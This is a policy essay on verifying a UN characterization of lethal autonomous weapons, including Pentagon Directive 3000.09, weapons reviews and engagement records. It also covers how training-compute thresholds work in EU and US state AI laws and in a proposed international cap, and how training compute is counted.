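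Software makes the difference even harder to see. The instructions "follow this tank" and "find a tank" can use the same camera and processor, and a technician can load either of them shortly before take-off. Wreckage helps only a little, because the impact often destroys the memory, and a surviving chip may show which modes the drone had but not which one the crew selected. Radio silence is also poor evidence that nobody was in control, because a pilot who steers through a fibre-optic cable, as many in Ukraine do, gives off no radio signal. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts have argued that LAWS have already been used in the war in Ukraine, but US defence officials have not verified the claims.

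An inspector with access to the code could answer more of these questions, but could not confirm that the weapon uses the inspected version in operation. Turkey has already objected to such access. The United Nations transcript for 4 September records its reservation, one of several, that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Other governments with arms industries would probably take the same view.

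Even full access to the weapon would not show how much judgment its human operators exercise. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, fired. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly and to trust the system. A log of the engagement would have shown a human decision, even though that decision was a very weak check on the machine.

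### A test of capability or a test of use

With a test of capability, a ministry can classify a drone when it signs the contract, and a seller can do so before exporting it, so neither has to wait until the weapon has hurt someone. A government also can't avoid the test by promising restraint, because a drone with an automatic mode is covered whatever orders its operators receive.

The test lacks a clear boundary, as three drones with the same hardware illustrate. The first has an automatic targeting mode that the crew can select from a menu. The second has the same mode behind a lock that only the manufacturer can open. The third has no such mode, but its hardware could run one after an update. The first can plainly act alone, and the second probably can. If the third also counts, so does almost any modern drone with a good camera, and the category becomes too broad to be useful. Counting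 only installed software seems more sensible, but a state could then keep the targeting software on a server, declare its whole fleet outside the characterization and load the update just before a war.

A test of use would avoid that puzzle by looking at what people did with the weapon. Czechia leaned this way, telling the GGE that the functions which people and machines perform "in a particular operational context" should be considered alongside a system's technical architecture. Such a test distinguishes a carefully supervised air-defence battery from one that its crew has left to run alone, which is closer to what worries most critics of these weapons. But it cannot be applied until somebody has used the weapon. A state could stockpile thousands of drones with an automatic mode and remain compliant until the first day of fighting, and by then the attacker would hold nearly all the evidence.

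Paragraph 25 uses both tests. A system is covered because of its capability, but the conduct of the people in a particular attack can exclude it. An official therefore has to classify the type once, before the armed forces adopt it, and then examine individual attacks while it is in service. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is suited to this second task. It catalogues realistic situations, in several domains of warfare, in which forces could use LAWS for targeting, so that lawyers and engineers can discuss a weapon together with its circumstances.

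A weapon that meets the characterization could still be lawful, depending on the rules that follow. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day, since it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon arrives. The paper also proposes prohibiting LAWS that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. A Harpy that hunts only military radars would meet the characterization and could still satisfy both of these stricter rules, but a drone that searches for human figures would be prohibited under the second.

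### How the Pentagon classifies its own weapons

The US Department of Defense has had to sort weapons in this way since 2012 under Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. Like the GGE's text, the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Autonomous weapons are those that select and engage targets by themselves once activated. They include "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which do not need that person's input. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. This class includes weapons that home in on a selected target and most fire-and-forget missiles, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target when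 it switches on.

An autonomous weapon normally must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the armed forces field it, the same panel must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The second review also covers test results, training and doctrine.

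Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are designed to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only materiel as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel
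- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming it

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive classifies the five weapons as follows, with paragraph 25 for comparison.

| Weapon | Paragraph 25 | Directive 3000.09 | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | inside | autonomous, operator-supervised | exempt |
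| Fire-and-forget missile locked on to one target | outside | semi-autonomous | none |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | inside, unless the crew determined the particular radar | autonomous | needed |
| Drone that follows a pilot's chosen target at the end | outside | semi-autonomous | none |
| Targeting system that cannot fire without approval | outside | semi-autonomous | none |
| The same system with an automatic mode | inside, unless the operator really determined the target | autonomous | needed, unless it is a defence against materiel |

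The two classifications define autonomy in much the same way but treat the ship's gun differently. The Pentagon acknowledges that the gun is autonomous but exempts it from the extra procedure. This seems a more honest way to protect a useful weapon than narrowing the definition to exclude it, and a treaty could include a similar exemption.

The directive also deals with switchable modes better than paragraph 25 does, because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if none of its modes is designed for autonomous operation. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require another review. Yet these rules rely on what the designers intended, which the GGE's chair refused to make part of his test and Norway thought too hard to prove. The Pentagon can rely on intention because it wrote the requirements, paid for the code and can order the contractor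 to explain it, but a foreign inspector has none of these advantages.

The directive is weak evidence that such a classification would work between states, because the department judges its own weapons and the label triggers a meeting of senior officials rather than a ban. The defence authorization act for 2025 gives Congress some view of the results by requiring regular reports on the approval and deployment of these weapons. The definitions are also being questioned inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than starting again, as the department pushes AI into more of its weapons.

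### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a more general review. When states that have joined the Protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer would normally read the specifications and test reports, ask whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target and whether its effects can be limited, and then approve it, reject it or attach conditions. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also calls for a legal review.

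To judge whether a weapon is lawful, the reviewer doesn't need paragraph 25, because an unlawful weapon is unlawful whatever it is called. But the review is the natural time to record whether the weapon is covered, since the reviewer can see the software. The review would work best if the tests resembled the conditions of use. The July 2026 draft of the elements contained duties to test LAWS "in realistic and variable operational environments" and to make their targeting functions adequately predictable and reliable, and the ICRC urged states to keep both.

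Software updates can make it unclear whether a weapon counts as new. Replacing the barrel of an old gun hardly calls for a legal review, but an update that lets a drone choose its own targets surely does, even if the drone looks the same. Other updates fall in between, such as those that improve recognition by a few per cent but also change which objects the drone mistakes for a tank. A state could reasonably ask for a legal review whenever an update changes what the weapon can identify, select or engage, and leave smaller changes to routine testing.

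These reviews do little to verify compliance, because the state that wants the weapon carries out the review, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result or even to say that a review took place. Turkey put on record that each state would conduct its reviews according to its own obligations. Human Rights Watch objected to a draft that described measures to prevent harm over a weapon's lifetime as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, because many states are already legally obliged to conduct reviews. Some governments prefer to share experience voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service, Australia hosted two expert meetings on good practice and has been publishing reports on them. Such exchanges may improve reviews in states that want to do them well, but they give nobody a way to check the others.

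### Keeping records of engagements

In 2013, before the CCW talks began, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more demanding approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They accepted that inspectors could not tell by examining a weapon whether a human controls it, so their proposal relied on records of its use. A state would record every engagement, including what the operator saw and which commands the operator gave, and would be able to name the accountable person. If somebody later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the state could produce the record.

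One proposal would use cryptography to stop a state from altering its record of an attack. A hash function turns a file of any size, such as a video, into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel of the video produces a different string, and nobody can rebuild the video from the string. The state would deposit the string with a treaty organization soon after the attack and keep the file to itself. If the organization later called for the file, it could run the same function and check the result against the deposited string.

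Armed forces would first object that combat footage reveals their sensors and tactics. The hash addresses much of this concern, because the organization learns nothing about the contents unless it requests a particular file, perhaps years later. It would still learn how many attacks there were and roughly when they happened. A state could deposit its strings in monthly batches to hide that, but it would then have a month to tamper with the files.

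A matching hash also proves only that nobody changed the file after the deposit. A state could run an attack without any operator and fabricate the footage beforehand or later the same day. AI tools make this easier in 2026 than it was in 2013. However, the fake footage would have to match evidence outside the state's control, such as the victim's own video, the time of the explosion and any radio traffic that others recorded. This is feasible for one attack, but doing it for thousands without a contradiction or a defector would be much harder.

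A simpler way to cheat is to keep no record of the forbidden attacks. Under the proposal a missing record would be a violation, so investigators would have to prove only whose weapon it was, not what its software did. That can be difficult when several armies own the same model. Israel, for example, has reportedly exported the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Ownership is even harder to prove for cheap drones built from commercial parts.

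The Patriot case suggests another weakness. A record can show that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator thought about it. A large set of records is better evidence than a single one. Suppose that a targeting system is wrong in 5% of its proposals and that an attentive operator catches every error. The chance that this operator approves 100 proposals in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the operator catches only half of the errors, the chance is still only about 8%. An inspector who found 100 approvals without a refusal, most of them made within a few seconds, would have good reason to suspect that the approvals were a formality. But the real error rate would be disputed and probably secret, and operators who knew of the test could refuse a few proposals for show.

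Records cannot prevent a state from switching its weapons to an automatic mode once a war is going badly. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would at best expose the switch afterwards, which may deter a government, but only if it expects to be held accountable.

The GGE's drafts came nearest to this idea with the word "traceable". An early version would have had states ensure that the effects of LAWS were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The chair dropped the passage from a later draft, and Human Rights Watch asked for its return. By July 2026, paragraph 39(c) again included requirements of traceability and explainability, which the ICRC welcomed. Under the early wording, at least, states would have owed the explanation to the commanders and operators of the weapon, and an outside inspector would have had no right to see it.

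## Where compute thresholds appear in law and in treaty proposals

The GGE's description of autonomous weapons is not legally binding, but several governments have written compute thresholds into law. The European Union's threshold has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Crossing any of these four thresholds triggers legal obligations, while caps on compute exist only in proposals.

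### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, introduced the threshold that American legislators still use, 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than that. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, they had to report planned or ongoing training, their measures to protect the trained model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what harm it can do. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

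The secretary of commerce could revise both figures. The order had no revenue condition and gave companies no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold was harmless. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. That ended the lower figure for biological models, and none of the later state laws restored it.

### A presumption in Europe

The EU AI Act treats training compute as evidence of a model's capability. According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act defines high impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provision took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

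A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model passes the threshold or will pass it. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue. Under Article 52, however, the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

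The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure, based on factors such as its parameter count, its training data and how many people use it. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train therefore can't be certain that it is free of the duties, and one whose model took 2 × 10^25 may be able to persuade the Commission to lift them. The figure mainly determines whether the Commission has to show that the duties should apply or the developer has to show that they shouldn't.

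The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation but can be blocked by the European Parliament or the member governments. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In late July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act, the threshold in force was still 10^25.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines added a lower figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Providers of such models owe lighter duties, mostly documentation, transparency and a copyright policy. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists three tests: at least 10^23 operations in training, an ability to produce language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions,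 and these rely on the vague wording that the number was meant to clarify. A weather-forecasting model would probably not count however large it was, and a smaller model might count if it showed "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined.

### Three states with the same formula

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier model", which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An official has to decide whether a model meets these three qualitative criteria before applying the compute threshold.

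The law also covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to take it past the compute threshold, so the duties can apply before the run reaches it. An official may therefore have to prove what the company intended.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

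The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without facing that penalty, although its employees could still sue under the law's whistleblower provisions. In practice, the revenue threshold matters as much as the compute threshold in determining who has reason to worry about the law. The penalty is also small for large developers. If the duties cost more than $1 million and concealing a model counted as a single violation, concealment would be cheaper than compliance even if detection were certain, though each missing document would probably count as a separate violation.

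New York now has almost the same rule as California. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's dangers.

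Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its law, SB 315, as modelled in significant part on the other two. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue figures and adds yearly independent audits of large developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties take effect in two stages, with the audits and risk frameworks in the second.

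None of the three laws lets a developer rebut the classification or an official designate a model that falls below the threshold. This makes the threshold clearer than the European one, but also more rigid. Officials can't change it themselves. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Legislature must adopt them. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois may also recommend changes.

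| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Figure | Second condition | Who may change the figure | Can a developer rebut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | none | secretary of commerce | no |
| AI Act, Article 51 | in force | 10^25 | general-purpose model | European Commission | yes |
| Commission guidelines | in use | 10^23 | type of output and range of tasks | European Commission | the figure is only indicative |
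| California, SB 53 | in force | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature | no |
| New York, RAISE Act | begins 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | as in California | Legislature | no |
| Illinois, SB 315 | begins 1 January 2027, audits in 2028 | 10^26 | as in California | Legislature | no |

### How lawmakers arrived at 10^25 and 10^26

Neither threshold is based on a finding that models become dangerous at that level of compute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that only a handful of companies were making them. The threshold identifies models by how they compare with the rest of the industry, which is why the Act provides for updating it.

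Heim and Koessler conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the American order was designed for future models, whose abilities would be hardest to predict, while the EU also wanted to see the leading models of the day. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. One had reported a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and outsiders estimated that several others, including GPT-4, had also exceeded it. The conclusion is an inference from which models the thresholds caught, not the drafters' own explanation, but it fits the Commission's account.

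Heim and Koessler also report that the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds therefore amounted to about 20 months of growth (log 10 / log 4 years), and new models would soon exceed a threshold set just above the largest models of 2023.

The states seem to have taken their figure from the order. SB 53 repeats the order's formula, down to "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, came between the two. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The bill paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million and would have let a new state agency set the compute figure from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1047*. A year after the veto, Newsom signed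 SB 53, which has the same compute figure but much lighter duties. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also pose catastrophic risks one day and need a further law.

That combination of a rough figure and light duties is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. In their scheme, the initial filter lets regulators see which models might be dangerous and makes companies spend money on finding out whether they are. Evaluations of the model then determine which safeguards it needs, and a developer may drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it creates, even though reaching that number does not in itself make the platform dangerous.

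Their scheme also calls for a higher threshold when the requirements are stricter, other things being equal, because each false alarm then imposes a greater burden.

### Proposals for an international cap

The proposals for a treaty reverse this relation and combine the strictest consequence with the lowest figure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to propose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition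 led by the United States and China with the following limits:

- Training runs of up to 10^22 operations need no approval.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval and are open to monitoring.
- Runs above 10^24 are prohibited.
- Further training of an existing model is prohibited above 10^23.

In the monitored band, a government would report each run before it began and give a technical body an estimate of the total operations and access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and both countries would have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Since either country could refuse, the band amounts to a licensing system, which is much stricter than any trigger now in law.

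The cap in the draft treaty is much lower than the thresholds in law. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of California's, but three times the proposed cap. By mid-2025, developers had made between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. Nobody could withdraw the ones whose parameters were public, so the draft has a separate limit on training them further.

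The draft's figures come from judgements about existing models. Models trained with about 10^22 operations, the reporting threshold, had so far seemed harmless. The cap of 10^24 was slightly below the leading models of August 2025, which left a margin for better training methods. The reporting threshold also fits the draft's limit on hardware, which would bar anyone from owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at full speed, so they would reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the cap.

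Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say they would rather limit what a model can do, if anyone could predict that before training. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they think too high a cap could be fatal. Heim and Koessler's rule favors a higher threshold because they were designing a filter, where missing a model means that a regulator learns of it late. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much harm a single missed model could do. Someone who thinks that one could end humanity will accept a ban on many harmless models, while someone who doubts this will see a cap at 10^24 as forbidding a great deal of useful work based on a crude proxy.

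Under the draft, the technical body could permit runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety testing, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Without permission, any run above the cap is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Under EU law, by contrast, a developer can train a model first and contest the presumption afterwards.

The head of the technical body could change the figures at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, as the CCW's 128 parties do, so either country could veto a decision.

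Scher and colleagues argue that treaties often use numerical caps because these avoid disputes over the meaning of words. One of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This precedent is less encouraging than they suggest. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, largely because the two governments disagreed about how to verify the size of each other's explosions, even though neither disputed what the limit meant.

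### Why the laws are weak evidence for a treaty

No treaty in force uses a compute threshold, so the evidence on how thresholds work comes from domestic law. It shows that lawmakers can settle on a figure quickly. Governors in three American states signed laws using 10^26 operations within about nine months, whereas the GGE needed years to agree on one paragraph. But New York and Illinois were following California, so the three laws do not reflect independent judgements that the figure was right.

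Passing a law is also easier than agreeing on a treaty. A legislature needs only a majority, and companies that opposed the law still have to obey it. At the CCW, any country can block a mandate or stay outside the resulting protocol. A law is easier to enforce too, because a state attorney general can take a developer to court, whereas no prosecutor could take China or the United States to court over a secret training run.

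The laws provide even less evidence about caps, because none of them has required a developer to give up a model. A company that reports a run above 10^26 operations loses some time and privacy. No regulator has yet had to find out whether a company would report honestly if doing so meant abandoning the run. The record is also short, since the federal government dropped its rule after 15 months and two of the state laws have not taken effect.

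### Military AI

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both the public and an army must still meet the Act's ordinary duties for that model. But a defence ministry that trained its own model for its own use would not have to notify regulators.

The American state laws reach a similar result without naming the military. New York's law applies to a "person", which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group, and the engrossed Illinois bill has the same definition. California's SB 53 has no such definition, but the US Constitution leaves states little power to regulate the federal government. All three texts exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic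 risks that developers must manage. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, an exception that New York's amended text lacks. A company that trains a frontier model therefore remains covered when it sells to the Pentagon, but it does not have to assess the dangers of the Pentagon's lawful use of the model.

Removing these exemptions would have little effect on the weapons discussed at the CCW. Software that finds tanks in a drone's video is not a general-purpose model, and training it takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. The Harpy was attacking radars long before anyone trained a model with that much compute.

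MIRI's draft has no general exemption for armed forces. Each government would promise not to conduct prohibited training runs and to stop companies from doing so. Inspectors could also examine the government's own runs in the monitored band. Defence ministries would have to show foreign inspectors their training code and data. In its reservations to the GGE's text, Turkey rejected any duty to share either.

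## Counting the training compute of a model

A compute threshold works only if somebody can state how many operations it took to train a model. Data centres have no instrument that displays this total, so the developer has to calculate it, often before training begins. More and more developers need to do this. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to exceed the EU's threshold within months.

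The most detailed instructions for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers may choose how to estimate compute. The annex describes two methods, one starting from the model's design and the other from the chips used to train it.

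### Counting from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This forward pass produces the model's prediction. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition to calculate how the parameter should change, and another pair to carry the error back to the previous layer. Together the two passes take six operations per parameter per token, so:

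training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Changing the parameters afterwards adds very little, because the software does it only once per batch of tokens, and a batch may contain millions.

One example in the guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training compute comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A token counts each time the model is trained on it. Another model in the annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission counted about 10 trillion training tokens.

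The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and the European Commission offers it only for some dense models. Many of the largest models instead divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 10^12 parameters, of which 10^11 are active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 3 × 10^13 tokens. Inactive parameters perform no operations, so the training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. An official who used all the parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above both. This mistake is easy to make because the annex defines the parameters in the formula as the "total number" and has no version for models with experts.

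The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. In a standard design, this adds a fraction of roughly L / (12 × w), where L is that length in tokens and w is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. With a width of 10,000, a text of 8,000 tokens adds about 7%, but a text of 100,000 tokens adds about 83%. The guidelines let developers ignore this work if the number of parameters, rather than the width, is much greater than L / 12. Any model with a billion parameters passes that test, so the use of parameters instead of width looks like a drafting error. The error has little effect as long as developers do most of their training on shorter texts.

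### Counting from the chips

The other method uses the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they actually achieve:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Chips rarely come near their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days (7.776 × 10^6 seconds) at 35% utilisation, they perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in total.

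The developer can read the number of chips and the training time from its records. Utilisation is harder to establish, and the European Commission assumes 50% in the examples in its annex. One example is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 35% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 4.6 × 10^23.

Peak speed also varies with numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision. The 90-day run then gives the following totals.

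| Utilisation | 16-bit, peak 10^15 per second | 8-bit, peak 2 × 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

All six totals fall between the EU's threshold and California's, so the developer could know its duties even if it was very unsure of its utilisation. With 25,000 chips, however, the totals would run from 4.9 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26, and whether California's law applied would depend on the assumptions.

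Training a given model on the same tokens takes the same number of operations at any numerical precision, though a run with 8-bit numbers finishes sooner than one with 16-bit numbers. Someone who estimates the count from chip time and applies the 16-bit speed to an 8-bit run will therefore miss half of the operations. Many runs mix precisions, so the developer has to work out an average speed. Cruder operations could be given less weight, since they arguably contribute less to the model, but regulators would then have to agree on a weight for every new number format.

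The two methods can also give different totals when both are applied correctly. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, training takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The guidelines let developers leave out these repeated operations. California's definition doesn't mention them, and the phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" seems to fit the larger total better. A run that comes to 8 × 10^25 operations by the formula could involve 1.07 × 10^26 on the chips, which exceeds California's threshold.

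### Which operations belong to the model

Either method needs a list of activities to include. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory paragraph at its start) mentions pre-training (the long initial run on broad data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The European Commission considers a complete list impossible. For the threshold of 10^25, its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For the lower figure of 10^23, which helps to identify general-purpose models, providers count only the operations that contribute directly to changes in the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

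The American definitions are much shorter. California's counts the compute used for the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's uses the same formula, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a nearly verbatim copy. Morrison Foerster summarises the Illinois count as the original run plus any material modifications. In all three states, a model could finish pre-training below the 10^26 threshold and exceed it through later training.

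Whether compute from an abandoned run counts toward a later model's total can depend on what the later model inherits. Suppose a company plans a run of 4 × 10^25 operations, abandons it after 3 × 10^25, then trains a smaller model from scratch with 9 × 10^24. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", so the smaller model's total is presumably 9 × 10^24. If the company had instead resumed from a copy saved after the first 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25, because the new model would have inherited that earlier training. In both cases the company should already have notified the Commission of the abandoned run, because it expected that run to pass the threshold.

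California's law has no rule on abandoned training runs, and their operations don't clearly count as part of the replacement model's "original training run." But the law also covers runs that a company only intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a company could be a frontier developer without ever finishing a frontier model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and training on them takes about six. Suppose pre-training a model with 10^11 active parameters took 8 × 10^24 operations. The model then writes 10^13 tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on a quarter of them. The writing takes 2 × 10^24 operations and the training takes 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25 including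 pre-training. If the writing were not counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The definitions in California and New York mention reinforcement learning but leave open whether the count includes attempts from which the model learned nothing. The annex to the EU guidelines doesn't mention the method, though the general rule suggests that every attempt counts. The annex excludes the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts, but has no rule on the operations the reward model performs when scoring. Scoring may also involve running programs written by the model being trained. California's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", read literally, might include the arithmetic inside those programs.

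The European Commission is more specific about synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10. A failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer discards the results, so a developer that discards every sample may count nothing, even though it would have to count them all if it kept 1%. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material.

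California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer generates most of it before the training run, so the natural reading excludes the compute used to generate it. But the definition only lists what the count "shall include", and a court could decide that the list isn't exhaustive.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one. The EU guidelines exclude the larger model's training compute from the student's total, but the compute used to generate the student's training data apparently counts if the data is private. Suppose the larger model took 10^26 operations to train and has 10^11 active parameters. It generates 10^12 tokens, and a student with 10^10 parameters trains on all of them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 operations and training the student takes 6 × 10^22. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^23, less than 0.3% of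 the larger model's, regardless of how much ability the student has acquired.

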